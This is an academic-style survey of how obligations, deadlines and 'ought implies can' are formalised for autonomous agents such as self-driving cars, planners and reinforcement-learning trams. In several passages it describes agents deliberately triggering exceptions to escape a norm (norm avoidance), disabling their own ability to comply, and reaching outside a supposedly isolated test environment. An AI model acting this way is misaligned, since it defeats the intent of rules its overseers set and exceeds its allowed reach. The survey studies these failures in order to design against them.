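The car is in the right-hand lane after an action if the action was moving right, or if the car was already there and the action was not moving left. The second condition deals with the frame problem, which is how to state compactly what an action leaves unchanged. For example, moving right does not switch off the headlights or empty the tank. With 20 actions and 100 fluents, writing a separate rule for every such non-effect could take almost 2,000 rules. Reiter's method needs only one axiom per fluent, which lists everything that makes the fluent true and everything that makes it false. The program treats all other actions as leaving the fluent unchanged.

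The program can answer questions about later situations by working backward, a method called regression. Suppose it has to determine whether the car is in the right-hand lane after moving right and then braking. Braking does not affect the lane, so the car is still where it was just after moving right, in the right-hand lane.

The designer still has to say which actions belong to the agent, but a program can then recalculate what the agent controls in each situation. While there is space on the right, the car can be in either lane after its next action. Once the lorry draws level, `move_right` is impossible, so the car's lane is fixed until the lorry has passed. Jones, by contrast, could not regain his missed chance to help his neighbours.

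### The last moment to comply

A fact can also become fixed before the deadline for changing it. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, describe an agent that plans the response to an earthquake, using actions that take time. One norm obliges it to block the main road within five units of time after it has detected the earthquake. Detection ends at time 2, so the deadline is time 7. The road is blocked only when the action of blocking it ends, so the action must both start and end before time 7. If blocking the road takes three units, the agent's options are as follows:

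| Time | Can the agent still comply? |
|---|---|
| 2 | Yes. If it starts now, it finishes at time 5. |
| 3 | Yes, but this is the last chance. It would finish at time 6. |
| 4 | No. It would finish at time 7, which is too late. |
| 7 | No. The deadline has arrived. |

From time 4 onward the violation is certain, although the deadline is not until time 7. A monitor can record the violation at the deadline, but a planner has to account for time 3, the last time the violation can be avoided.

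Drivers face the same problem when they brake. Kayser and Nouioua (2006), in *Representing Knowledge about Norms*, wanted a program to read short car-crash reports sent to insurers and find what a human reader would take to be the cause. Their norms describe what people normally expect of drivers and are not limited to the highway code. An event is controllable by an agent at time t if and only if one of these conditions holds:

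- The event does not occur at t.
- The event was predictable for the agent, and the agent is in a position at t to meet the precondition for avoiding its effect.

The first condition makes every absent event controllable. This sounds odd but is harmless, because the program uses the definition to check whether an uncontrollable event prevents an agent from keeping things as they are, and an absent event cannot do that. The second condition requires both foresight and ability. A driver does not control the effect of a patch of ice they could not foresee, or of an obstacle they could foresee but are already too close to avoid.

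In the first report they analysed, driver A was turning right and saw B's car coming the other way, partly in A's lane because B was overtaking a parked vehicle. A was driving slowly and stopped. B was driving faster, could not stop, and scraped A's bumper. The program reasons backward from the collision at state 2:

1. At state 1, the two cars are in the same lane and facing each other, so both drivers must stop.
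2. Braking brings a car to a stop by the next state only if the car is already moving fairly slowly. B's is not, so B is unable to stop. The program classes this failure as a "derived anomaly", meaning one that results from an earlier failure.
3. B had to stop at state 1 and did not meet the precondition for stopping. A rule therefore carries the duty back one step, so that B had to slow down at state 0.
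4. At state 0, B could have slowed down by braking, but did not. This is the "basic anomaly", which the program reports as the cause.

This lets a court respect "ought implies can" and still hold B responsible, because the fault lies at a time when B could have done better. But the rule in step 3 applies even if B could not have known at state 0 that stopping would be necessary, and a hedge hid the street. The rule also works only in hindsight, because at state 0 there is no collision to reason back from. To advise a driver at state 0, a program needs a general norm that keeps stopping possible. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) includes such a norm for autonomous vehicles on German motorways, which must drive slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see.

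Kayser and Nouioua analysed 60 reports by hand and wrote about 100 rules that find the same cause as human readers. But they wrote the rules after reading the reports, and they say the result is not yet meaningful.

### Duties that actions create and cancel

If actions change what an agent can do, they can also change what it must do. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, treat obligation as a fluent. Their example is an agent that opens a door at work:

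| Time | Action | Duty afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Walk to the door | none |
| 30 | Unlock the door | Get it locked again |
| 40 | Lock the door | Notify the manager |
| 50 | Notify the manager | none |

The formal definition resembles standard deontic logic, with situations in place of possible worlds. O(s′, s) means that situation s′ is an acceptable alternative to s, and a statement is obligatory in s if it is true in all acceptable alternatives. Since O is a fluent, it has a successor-state axiom that treats three kinds of action differently. Walking neither creates nor cancels a duty, so the axiom extends each old alternative by the same action. Unlocking creates a duty by keeping only alternatives in which the door is locked. Notifying the manager cancels a duty by making the required fact true. Kalala and colleagues state as a theorem that a duty begins with the action that produces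 it and persists until an action fulfils it. They also extend regression to obligations, so a program can trace a duty back through the actions that led to it.

The paper's axiom for cancelling a duty fails in the door example. To cancel the duty to notify the manager, it keeps only alternatives in which the manager has not been notified. But all the alternatives are reached by notifying the manager, so by the theory's own axiom for notification, none of them qualifies. A statement is obligatory if it is true in every remaining alternative, which is trivially the case when none remain, so after time 50 everything is obligatory instead of nothing. The proof that duties stop assumes that at least one alternative remains.

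A designer can avoid this by storing each duty as an ordinary fluent:

must_lock(do(a, s)) ↔ a = unlock ∨ (must_lock(s) ∧ a ≠ lock)

This axiom produces the door's timeline correctly, but with it the program no longer derives duties from other duties, so a duty to lock both doors does not automatically include a duty to lock each one.

Under either version, the duty remains when the agent can no longer fulfil it. If the lock breaks just after the agent has opened the door, must_lock stays true although locking is impossible. The program can detect this mismatch by comparing the agent's duties with the preconditions of its actions. It cannot yet record a violation, because Kalala and colleagues leave violations and contrary-to-duty obligations to future work. Their duties also have no deadlines, so an agent that leaves the door unlocked forever is never late in locking it. Their actions do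 have times, which a designer could use to define a violation as a duty still in force after a given time.

### Ranking whole histories

Kalala and colleagues attach duties to facts, such as the door being locked, whereas Claßen and Delgrande (2020), in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, attach them to actions. Their rule δ ⇒ γ means that if the agent is committed to doing δ, it ought to do γ. Both δ and γ can be complex actions written in GOLOG, a programming language built on the situation calculus. They extend GOLOG to express that an agent refrains from an action or performs it in a certain manner, such as closing a door gently. Two further forms of the rule specify what the agent ought to do immediately before or after something else.

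Chisholm's example then becomes three rules: the agent ought to help; if it is going to help, it ought to tell the neighbours just beforehand; and if it is not going to help, it ought not to tell them just beforehand. Claßen and Delgrande rank the possible courses of action with a method equivalent to System Z, which Boutilier also used. They then compile the ranking into the action theory as a number that starts at 0 and rises with each bad action. An ordinary planner can minimise this number without deontic reasoning.

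For Chisholm's rules, the compiled theory adds 0 for helping right after telling, 2 for doing anything else right after telling, and 1 for any action that does not come right after telling. Two-step plans therefore have these totals:

| Plan | First action | Second action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell, then help | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Do something else, then help | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Do something else, then stay home | 1 | 1 | 2 |
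| Tell, then stay home | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The method ranks the right plans as best and worst. But it scores helping unannounced no better than staying at home, which is hard to accept, since Jones's main duty was to help. It also keeps penalizing the agent after it has done its duty. An agent that tells, helps and then rests gets a penalty of 1 for resting, because the rule about helping applies again at every step. A duty stored as a fluent, such as the duty to lock the door, ends once the agent fulfils it. The compiled ranking is better suited to standing prohibitions such as the one on murder, the other main example.

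Claßen and Delgrande deliberately keep the total from ever falling, because in their view nobody can undo a bad act. That is right for a killing, but it means the cottage owner gets no credit for removing a forbidden fence. They also ignore preconditions for simplicity, so only the past is fixed and every action is always possible, even moving right when there is a lorry alongside the car. The compilation also assumes that the ranking is the same in every situation, which they guarantee only for rules that contain no fluents. "If an emergency vehicle is approaching, move right" contains one, so the guarantee does not cover it.

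### Pricing violations against goals

An agent usually has something to achieve besides obeying norms. Shams and colleagues let it weigh the two against each other. Each of their norms has five parts: whether it is an obligation or a prohibition, the action that activates it, the action it concerns, a deadline, and the cost of violating it. Each goal has a value. A plan must achieve at least one goal, and its utility is

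utility = total value of the goals achieved − total cost of the norms violated

In the earthquake scenario, running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp is worth 18. If the agent detects poison in the water, it must stop the supply within two units of time or take a penalty of 10. If it detects shocks, it must not build a shelter for the next three units of time, or it takes a penalty of 5. Suppose it has detected both, and the hospital cannot open if the water stops.

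| Plan | Goals achieved | Value | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the water on, delay the shelter | both | 43 | 10 | 33 |
| Keep the water on, build the shelter at once | both | 43 | 15 | 28 |
| Stop the water, delay the shelter | camp only | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The best plan supplies the hospital with poisoned water. The numbers are illustrative, and any penalty above 25 would reverse the choice. But the designer has to consider every goal when setting each penalty, whereas the weights in a program that only compares violations need to be consistent with one another. The goal is also badly described, since it requires that the hospital have water but not that the water be safe.

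Comparing complete plans lets the planner detect a missed deadline in advance. A plan that starts blocking the road at time 4 already counts as violating the norm, so the planner can find the last chance to comply without a separate calculation. Shams and colleagues implemented the method in answer set programming and proved that the implementation is sound and complete, meaning it returns all the solutions of the formal model and nothing else. They present it as a proof of concept.

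Other agents may interrupt a plan by changing the state of the world. The agent then plans again from the state it finds. As replanning is defined, this can erase a duty, because a state contains only fluents and a norm applies to a plan only if the plan includes the action that activates it. If the agent detects poison and has to replan before it stops the water, the new plan does not include the detection, so the duty is missing unless the designer carries it over. Storing active duties as fluents would solve this problem, but it would not help with an agent that never tests for poison, since the duty then never arises.

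### When another car cuts in

Driving rules have to allow for changes that other people cause. On a motorway, a driver has to keep a safe distance from the car ahead, but another car can make the gap too short at any moment by moving into it. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore give the driver time to restore the distance. They write the rule in metric temporal logic, which can state how long ago something happened. In their formula, o is another vehicle and "ego" is the autonomous one. With the temporal operators spelled out, it reads:

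```
always (
    o is in ego's lane  and  o is in front of ego
    and not once in the last 3 seconds
        (o is cutting in, and was not cutting in just before)
    implies  ego keeps a safe distance from o )
```

The inner bracket marks when the cut-in begins. For the next three seconds the rule's condition is false, so a short gap is not a violation. After that, the ordinary duty applies again.

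The safe distance is the gap that the car needs in order to stop without a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can:

safe distance = v² / 2b − v′² / 2b′ + v·t

Here v is the car's speed, b its strongest braking and t its reaction time, while v′ and b′ are the speed and strongest braking of the vehicle ahead. Maierhofer and colleagues use 10 m/s² for b, 10.5 m/s² for b′ and 0.3 seconds for t. If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11.1 metres.

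Suppose another car cuts in 8 metres ahead at the same speed. The gap is about 3 metres too short, which is fixed at that moment but becomes controllable within a second. If the autonomous car brakes gently, at 1 m/s² for one second, its speed falls to 29 m/s, the safe distance falls to about 7.9 metres and the gap grows to 8.5, so the car complies with two seconds to spare. If it does nothing, the gap is still 8 metres when the three seconds are over, and the car is in violation.

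The excuse also depends on who caused the short gap. It applies only if the other vehicle moves toward the autonomous car's lane. If the autonomous car changes lanes and ends up 8 metres behind someone, the formula gives it no time. This is reasonable because the car could have stayed where it was.

The designers chose the figure of three seconds, and the formula does not test whether the car can recover in that time. It also imposes no duty during those three seconds, so a car that speeds up after a cut-in does not violate the rule until they have passed. Maierhofer and colleagues checked the rule against recorded traffic of more than 2,500 vehicles, and only about 63% complied, even with the allowance for cut-ins.

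A draft EU requirement for automated driving defines the limit by ability instead. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) reproduces the formula, under which the vehicle has to avoid a collision with a vehicle cutting in whenever

time to collision ≥ (difference in speed) / 2a + τ/2 + reaction time

where a is the deceleration the vehicle reaches and τ is the time it takes to reach it. For example, with a speed difference of 10 m/s, a deceleration of 5 m/s², half a second to reach it and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the limit is 1.35 seconds. A collision that would come sooner than this counts as beyond what the requirement demands. The analysis objects that the clock starts only when the other vehicle is more than 30 centimetres into the lane. It argues that an automated vehicle could notice the sideways movement much earlier and so avoid all such conflicts, although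 it may have to steer when the other vehicle cuts in very close, because braking may not be enough. In Kayser and Nouioua's terms, the draft tests whether the vehicle could still avoid the event but neglects how early the event was predictable.

Later work does not always keep the exception. *SanDRA* (2025) describes a system in which a large language model suggests driving actions and a separate program checks them against traffic rules. Its safe-distance rule leaves out the cut-in exception for simplicity. Taken literally, this rule makes every action fail the check just after a cut-in, because the gap is already too short at the first step. The system would then have to use its fail-safe plan, although gentle braking is enough. The answer set program with two hard norms failed in the same way, because a fixed fact left the car without any permitted option.

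### Side effects, other agents and unlisted powers

An action can change more than its designer had in mind. Reiter's solution to the frame problem assumes that each axiom lists every action that affects its fluent. If the designer leaves out the fact that moving right blocks a bus stop, the bus stop stays clear in the program's model. The program gives no warning, because a forgotten effect and a real non-effect are represented in the same way.

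One kind of side effect changes which norms apply. In an example from *MakSafe* (2026), a car at 5 m/s approaches a point where its lane splits. A vehicle in the left branch is also moving at 5 m/s, while one in the right branch is moving at 2 m/s. The rule is that the car must not be within two seconds of hitting the vehicle in front. The car complies if it goes left but not if it goes right, because the branch determines which vehicle is in front. It can also slow down so that it does not reach the split within two seconds, in which case no vehicle is in front and the rule cannot be violated. Whether there is a slow vehicle in front therefore depends on what the car does, and is not a fixed fact about traffic. A program that evaluated this condition once, before choosing a lane, would give the wrong answer for one of the branches.

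The model must also include other agents' behaviour. In the situation calculus, as Kalala and colleagues put it, named actions cause every change in the world, so the designer has to include a lorry drawing level as an action and leave it off the list of actions the car can perform. The program then has to predict when such actions will happen. *SanDRA* acknowledges that its safety guarantee depends on how accurate the predictions of other road users are. Another approach is to calculate how much disturbance the agent can tolerate. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) does this for an autonomous car that meets a fire truck at an intersection and has to stay at least 3 metres away from it for 10 seconds. The car can guarantee this as long as the disturbance to its velocity stays below a calculated limit of about 2.09, in the model's units. Keeping the distance is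 then controllable in the strict sense, because the car succeeds under any disturbance within that limit.

A power that nobody listed is the hardest omission to find. Shams and colleagues assume that the agent has complete knowledge of the available actions and that everything is permitted unless a norm prohibits it. These assumptions are reasonable for a planner that can only combine the actions in its file, but they are dangerous for an agent that can discover new ones, because nobody will have prohibited an action that nobody thought of. For example, a designer who trusts that a test environment is isolated will list the state of outside systems as a fixed fact. A program that uses only controllable facts then derives no duty to leave those systems alone, even if the agent later finds a way to reach them.

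Obligations and prohibitions therefore need different defaults. An obligation to change something the agent cannot change is impossible to meet, so a designer should include only powers the agent is known to have. A prohibition on changing something the agent cannot change is harmless while the agent lacks the power, and it already applies if the agent turns out to have it. The designer can therefore prohibit changes to facts that are supposed to be out of reach. The designer can also forbid actions missing from the list until someone has reviewed them. This is much less restrictive than the paranoid attitude, which yielded no plan in any of the traffic scenarios, because the ordinary actions on the list remain available.

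## Does a duty lapse if the agent made it impossible?

An agent can lose powers as well as discover them, sometimes on purpose. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind the car while the lane to the right is free. Instead of moving over, the car speeds up until it is level with a lorry in that lane. It can no longer move right, so its lane has become a fixed fact. If only controllable facts can be obligatory, the car's own action has released it from the duty to move right.

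### What a program has to remember

Some philosophers reject "ought implies can" and hold that the duty persists. This reply is the easiest to program, because the car only has to store the duty to move right until it has moved or the ambulance has gone, without checking whether moving is possible. Kalala and colleagues' duties already work this way. If the norms are weighted, the leftover duty doesn't change the car's choice, because every option the car still has violates it and carries the same extra penalty. The duty affects the choice again as soon as the lorry falls behind. If the norms are hard constraints, however, an impossible duty leaves the program with no solution. The stored duty is also the same whether the car drew level with the lorry or the lorry drew level with the car, so it doesn't show who is to blame.

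A designer who accepts the principle can let the duty lapse but record a violation. Carmo and Jones's ideal obligations allow this, since they take account of what the agent could have done. The record must contain the duty, the time at which the last chance to comply ended, and whatever ended it. Without the cause, a car with jammed steering gets the same entry as one that blocked its own way. The agent must also count the violation as a penalty when it plans. A planner that minimises penalties will block its own way if doing so carries a smaller penalty than staying in its lane, and equal penalties remove that incentive.

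We can also place the fault earlier. While the lane was free, the car had a duty not to make moving right impossible, and it broke that duty when it drew level with the lorry. This reply is consistent with "ought implies can", because the car could have kept its speed. Kayser and Nouioua's program similarly traces a crash back to the last moment at which a driver could have slowed down. To apply such a duty in advance, a program needs a list of the duties in force and a model that predicts which actions would remove the last way to fulfil any of them.

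The difficulty is deciding how far back the earlier duty reaches. Almost every action rules out some option, and a car that had to stay ready for every possible ambulance could never overtake a lorry. A workable rule would require the car to stay able to meet duties already in force, and to always keep a short list of abilities, such as being able to stop within the distance it can see.

| Reply | What the program stores | If the car blocked its own way | If the lorry blocked it |
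|---|---|---|---|
| The duty persists | The duty, until the car fulfils it or it expires | The duty remains | The duty remains |
| The duty lapses, with a record | The duty, the last chance to comply and what ended it | Violation | Excuse |
| The car broke an earlier duty | The duties in force and a model of what each action rules out | Violation of the earlier duty | No violation |

### Impossible promises and paralysed rescuers

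Philosophers often defend "ought implies can" as part of what "ought" means, so it matters how ordinary speakers use the word. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015) reports eight online experiments on this with US residents, with about 40 people reading each version of a story. In the first, Walter has promised to pick up Brown from the airport, but a serious car accident leaves him physically unable to go. Participants chose one of four statements pairing "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". Eighty percent chose "obligated but not able", and everyone who read this version agreed that Walter was literally unable to go.

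The pattern held in stories about more serious harm and with the words "ought" and "duty". It also held when a bystander paralysed since birth saw a girl drowning (95%), and when no human could have swum fast enough to save her (95%). In the last experiment, with 79 participants, 85% of those asked about Walter's obligation said he was obligated but unable, but 97% of those asked about blame said he was unable and not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that "ought implies can" conflicts with common sense, but that "blame implies can" may be part of it.

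Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, argue that the four statements do not test the principle. Walter's story contains a duty and then an inability, so "obligated but not able" is a good summary of it, even for someone who thinks the accident cancelled the duty. They gave 123 people the same story with different versions of the statements:

- With the original wording, 88% chose "obligated but not able".
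- With the two halves reversed, so that the inability came first, 47.5% chose the equivalent statement.
- With "obligated, even if he is not able" set against "not obligated, because he is not able", only 5% chose "obligated".

In a second study, the researchers asked people who had chosen "obligated but not able" whether they meant that Walter was still obligated after the accident. Of the 31 who also agreed that he was literally unable to go, 23 said no.

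Kurthy and colleagues then repeated four of the stories with small changes. They first checked that participants understood the inability, then asked for a personal opinion and offered only two answers: still obligated, or not obligated. The results reversed:

| Story | Buckwalter and Turri: has the duty but is unable | Kurthy and colleagues: not obligated |
|---|---|---|
| Walter cannot keep his promise | 80% | 99% (126 of 127) |
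| A paralysed playground worker cannot remove broken glass | 98% ("ought"), 88% ("duty") | 86% of 86 |
| A lifeguard cannot reach both swimmers | 93% | 79% of 42 |
| A suddenly paralysed bystander cannot save a drowning girl | 88% | 73% of 41 |

The words "because" and "even if" might have pushed people toward answering "not obligated", so in the playground story Kurthy and colleagues left them out for some participants. The share who answered "not obligated" barely changed (84%, compared with 88%). Many of those who still answered "obligated" explained that the person should at least try, or should warn someone, which are different duties.

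The reply is convincing for Walter but less complete for the bystander paralysed since birth, who never had a duty he could later lose. Readers of the bystander's case may still have meant only that the situation calls for a rescue, and Kurthy and colleagues did not retest that case with their improved question.

### The man who stayed at home

None of these people caused their own inability on purpose. Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016) tested a case in which someone does, in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*. Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version he leaves on time, but his car breaks down at 11:45. In the other he decides he does not want to go and stays home until 11:45. Either way, he can no longer arrive by noon.

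Participants read both versions and rated, from −50 to 50, whether it was still true at 11:45 that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. The Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant's 'ought implies can' principle* (2016) gives a sample of 79. *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016), a companion article by the same four researchers, reports that 68% denied that Adams still ought to go when his car had broken down, while 60% said he still ought to when he had deliberately stayed at home. The question was about a time after Adams had become unable to go, so participants cannot just have been summarizing the story.

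Two more experiments tested what caused the difference. One used only stories in which the agent was not at fault, and found that "ought" judgments correlated with judgments of blame but not with judgments of ability. The other compared promises with wishes, such as wanting to see a film. Participants said that the agent ought to do the impossible thing only when he had promised to do it and was to blame for being unable, and even then only half of them said so.

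Chituc and colleagues take this to show that people deny an impossible duty in order to excuse the agent, and affirm the duty when they see no excuse. Kurthy and colleagues reanalysed the data from the third experiment, counting only participants who denied that the agent could act. In that group, "ought" judgments correlated with both ability (r = 0.32) and blame (r = 0.40). In the second experiment, the correlations were 0.07 and 0.24. It is therefore unclear whether blame explains the whole effect. Kurthy and colleagues also suspect that participants misread the self-inflicted cases, since it is odd to promise a friend lunch and then strand oneself without telling the friend. They limit their conclusion to inabilities that are not self-imposed.

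### What ordinary usage can settle

Henne and colleagues' argument from these results depends on a test for meaning. If "bachelor" entails "male", competent speakers who know that Pat is not male will refuse to call Pat a bachelor. If "ought" entails "can" in the same way, speakers who know that Adams can't be at lunch should refuse to say that he ought to be there. Most of them did say it, which is good evidence that the principle is not true by definition. "Ought" may still be connected to ability, since speakers may normally assume that a person can do what they say the person ought to do, and drop the assumption when the person is at fault.

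Supporters of the principle could answer that philosophers use a more refined "ought" than the participants did. Henne and colleagues reply that those philosophers would have to explain what their "ought" means and why it is better, and that their theories might then no longer address the moral questions other people ask. After an accident, people commonly stop saying that the victim ought to keep an appointment. Henne and colleagues think this reaction, which seems to support the principle, is a response to the victim's innocence.

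They concede that a narrower principle, limited to first-person judgments about the present or future, may be true. A machine needs this version when it chooses an action. When asked about Adams at 11:45, a person can judge that he still ought to be there at noon without thinking that this is useful advice. The experiments therefore don't show whether an impossible duty should influence a car's next move. They are more relevant to how the car should report what it did. If a delivery robot strands itself and then reports that it had no duty to deliver, many people would probably reject the report, although all the stories in these experiments are about humans.

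### Professor Procrastinate

Adams's failure lies in the past, but an agent may also be able to predict that it will fail later. The standard example comes from *Oughts, Options, and Actualism*, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published in 1986. Someone invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. The next best is that he declines and someone less qualified writes it. The worst is that he accepts and never writes it. This is what would happen if he accepted, because he would keep putting the review off even though he could write it.

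Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, compare what would actually happen after each choice. He wouldn't write the review if he accepted, so they conclude that he ought to decline. Possibilists ask what he would do in the best course of action open to him. He can accept and then write the review, so they conclude that he ought to accept. In a program like Boutilier's, the dispute is about whether "he writes the review next month" is a controllable atom when he answers the invitation today.

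The main objection to actualism is that it lets people escape duties through their own faults. A diligent professor would have to accept the invitation, while Procrastinate is excused because he is lazy. The same reasoning can support committing a serious wrong if the agent would otherwise commit a worse one, even when the agent could refrain from both. Jackson and Pargetter hold that Procrastinate ought to accept and write, since that combination is better than any alternative to it. So he ought to accept and write but ought not to accept, and he cannot satisfy both requirements.

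Possibilism has the opposite problem. If Procrastinate follows it and accepts, he brings about the worst outcome, which he could have predicted. Possibilists can answer with a contrary-to-duty obligation: he ought to accept and write, but if he is not going to write, he ought to decline. His failure to write then still counts as a fault, and he has a useful fallback. This leaves open whether he may decline today because he predicts that he won't write.

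The prediction of whether he will write the review is also rarely certain. Suppose a finished review is worth 10, a review by someone else 6 and no review 0. If the probability that he writes it is p, accepting has an expected value of 10p, so he should accept only if p is above 0.6. This calculation helps him decide whether to accept, but it doesn't settle whether he is to blame, because a low p may be his own doing.

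Douglas Portmore's securitism bases an agent's obligations on what it can secure by what it intends now. If Procrastinate would write the review after firmly resolving today to do it, he ought to make that resolution and accept. If no resolution would last, he can't now prevent his later failure, and he should decline. This is a sensible rule for a machine to use when choosing. A robot that tends to postpone deliveries should first check whether it can reserve the time, and treat the delay as fixed only if it can't. The designer should still record the tendency as a fault, or the robot will keep turning down work it could have learned to do.

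### Learning to make a norm inapplicable

An agent can also avoid a duty without losing any ability, by making an exception apply. In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) calls this norm avoidance and studies it in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward over time.

One of his examples is an autonomous tram that must keep to the speed limit unless it is behind schedule. Waiting longer at a stop brings in more passengers and therefore more reward. It also makes the tram late, so that it may then speed. The tram can learn this without any plan to evade the rule. Early in training it sometimes waits by chance, collects the extra reward and speeds without a penalty. A standard learning rule, Q-learning, then raises its estimate of how good it was to wait:

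new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [reward + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s. The learning rate α controls how much each experience changes the estimate, and γ controls the weight given to later rewards. The value of the later stages of the journey passes back, step by step, to the decision to wait. Penalties for violations do not prevent this, because waiting is not a violation, and neither is speeding once the tram is late.

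Alcaraz therefore separates three notions:

- An exception **defeats** a norm when the exception's condition is true, as when the tram is late.
- **Non-compliance** is doing what a norm forbids, or not doing what it requires, whether or not an exception applies.
- A **violation** is non-compliance with a norm that no exception has defeated.

He gives the agent a signal C, which is −1 for non-compliance and 0 otherwise, and a signal D, which is −1 when a norm is defeated and 0 otherwise. The violation signal is V = min(0, C − D). A tram that speeds while on schedule gets V = −1, but a late tram gets V = 0 whether it speeds or not. A program that receives only V therefore cannot distinguish using the exception from obeying the norm.

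The program must also record who caused the exception. Alcaraz holds an agent responsible if it chose an action when another available action carried a lower expected risk of defeating the norm. In that case, the program sets a flag and keeps it for later decisions. The flag is necessary because a tram that ran needlessly slowly and one delayed by a signal failure may end up in the same state.

Not every use of an exception counts as avoidance. It is acceptable if something outside the agent caused the exception and the agent has no fully compliant way to reach its goal. It is also acceptable if the exception arose while the agent was pursuing another goal in a compliant way, and the agent had no compliant alternative that would have left the norm in force. (Alcaraz's wording requires both conditions at once, but his examples make sense only if either is enough.)

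### Three remedies and six small tests

Each remedy ranks actions by several learned values in strict order, so that a later value only breaks ties left by the earlier ones.

- **Lex** first minimises violations, then non-compliance under exceptions that the agent itself caused, and then maximises reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two steps before reward: reach as many goals as possible, then minimise all remaining non-compliance.
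- **Lex-O** uses the same order as Lex-C but forgives an exception that the agent caused on a compliant route to another goal.

Alcaraz tested them in six small environments where the outcome of every action is certain, and compared them with an agent that only maximises reward. When a method rated two courses of action equally, he counted the worse one.

| Situation | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
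|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the road and there is no other route | Drive on the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| An obstacle blocks the road but there is a longer route | Take the longer route | no | no | yes | yes |
| An energy agent may buy from the national grid only if it has used less shared energy than is optimal | Use the optimal amount and buy nothing | no | yes | yes | yes |
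| The same agent could use less in order to share with neighbours | Share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| A tram could wait in order to become late | Leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A tram could wait at a busy stop to serve more people | Wait, keep to the limit and shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |
| **Total correct** | | **1** | **4** | **5** | **6** |

Lex is not responsible for the obstacle, so it goes straight to comparing rewards and takes the pavement even though a longer route exists. Lex-C will not buy energy after sharing it, because it treats any exception it caused as suspect. Lex-O handles both cases correctly, but unlike Lex, both Lex-O and Lex-C need the designer to label the goals.

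A perfect score here is only modest evidence, because Alcaraz built the six cases from the same distinctions as his definition: who caused the exception, whether there is a compliant route, and whether there is a second goal. The tests show that Lex-O implements the definition when outcomes are certain, but the criterion for responsibility may be too strict when they are uncertain. For example, if a car chooses a road with a 2% risk of obstruction over one with a 1% risk and meets an obstacle, it counts as responsible. Under Lex it will then refuse to use the pavement, although it did nothing to evade the rule.

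The learning rule also has Professor Procrastinate's problem. It values each action as if the agent would later do whatever earns the most, even if the agent's other priorities will prevent it. Suppose a tram earns 10 by waiting and then speeding, 4 by waiting and keeping to the limit, and 6 by leaving on time. Under Lex, waiting and leaving on time tie on the first two criteria, because a tram that has waited can still keep to the limit. The tram then waits, because the estimated reward for waiting is 10. But once it is late, its flag makes it keep to the limit, so it earns 4 instead of 6. To correct this, the program would have to estimate the reward from the actions the tram will actually choose.

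The flag could also handle cases where an agent makes itself unable to comply. If a designer writes "the car cannot move right" as an exception to the duty to make way, a car that blocks its own way has itself defeated the norm. The program can then count staying in the lane against that car, while excusing one that a lorry has boxed in.

### When avoidance is legitimate

People also avoid norms. Alcaraz attributes the rise in dog adoptions during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly to people who wanted a reason to go outside. He doubts that a law could fairly prevent this, since it would also stop genuine dog lovers, and people have a right to adopt a dog whatever their reasons. He argues that artificial agents have no such rights, so designers can require ideal behaviour from them as well as permissible behaviour.

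But even an ideal agent sometimes ought to stop a norm from applying. If the cottage owner gives the dog away, as the main rule against dogs requires, the duty to put up a warning sign disappears. Nobody would object if someone avoided the duty to return a car by never borrowing one. The late tram is different because the exception exists for delays that nobody chose. These cases differ in whether the people who made the rule would mind if someone changed its condition on purpose, which the formula for a conditional norm does not include. A designer would have to mark each condition as one the agent should prevent, may change freely, or must not bring about to escape the norm.

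Alcaraz's definition covers only exceptions, so it misses an agent that keeps a norm from ever becoming active. Shams and colleagues' earthquake planner, for example, could do this by never testing the water for poison. The definition also misses two agents that cooperate by each triggering the exception that frees the other, because neither would count as responsible for the exception it uses. Alcaraz leaves this case to future work.

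## How have such rules worked in tests with learning agents and robots?

In Alcaraz's six small environments, the outcome of every action is certain. The arcade game Pac-Man is a harder test because its ghosts move at random. The player steers Pac-Man through a maze and wins by eating all the food pellets. The game ends if a ghost catches him, but after he eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" and he can eat them for 200 points each. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues took a program that had already learned to play and added the norm that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. In their maze, this norm lowers the highest possible score from 2,170 to 1,370.

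### Rules that can lose to other rules

They wrote the norm in defeasible deontic logic, in which one rule can defeat another. A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a ranking of conflicting rules. A strict rule always gives its conclusion when its conditions hold. A defeasible rule gives its conclusion unless a conflicting rule prevents it. A defeater only blocks other rules, so designers use it for permissions that act as exceptions. The car's two norms look like this, with `=>` marking a defeasible rule:

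```
yield:  e  =>  O r         % emergency vehicle: move right
spare:  c  =>  O not r     % cyclist on the right: do not
spare > yield
```

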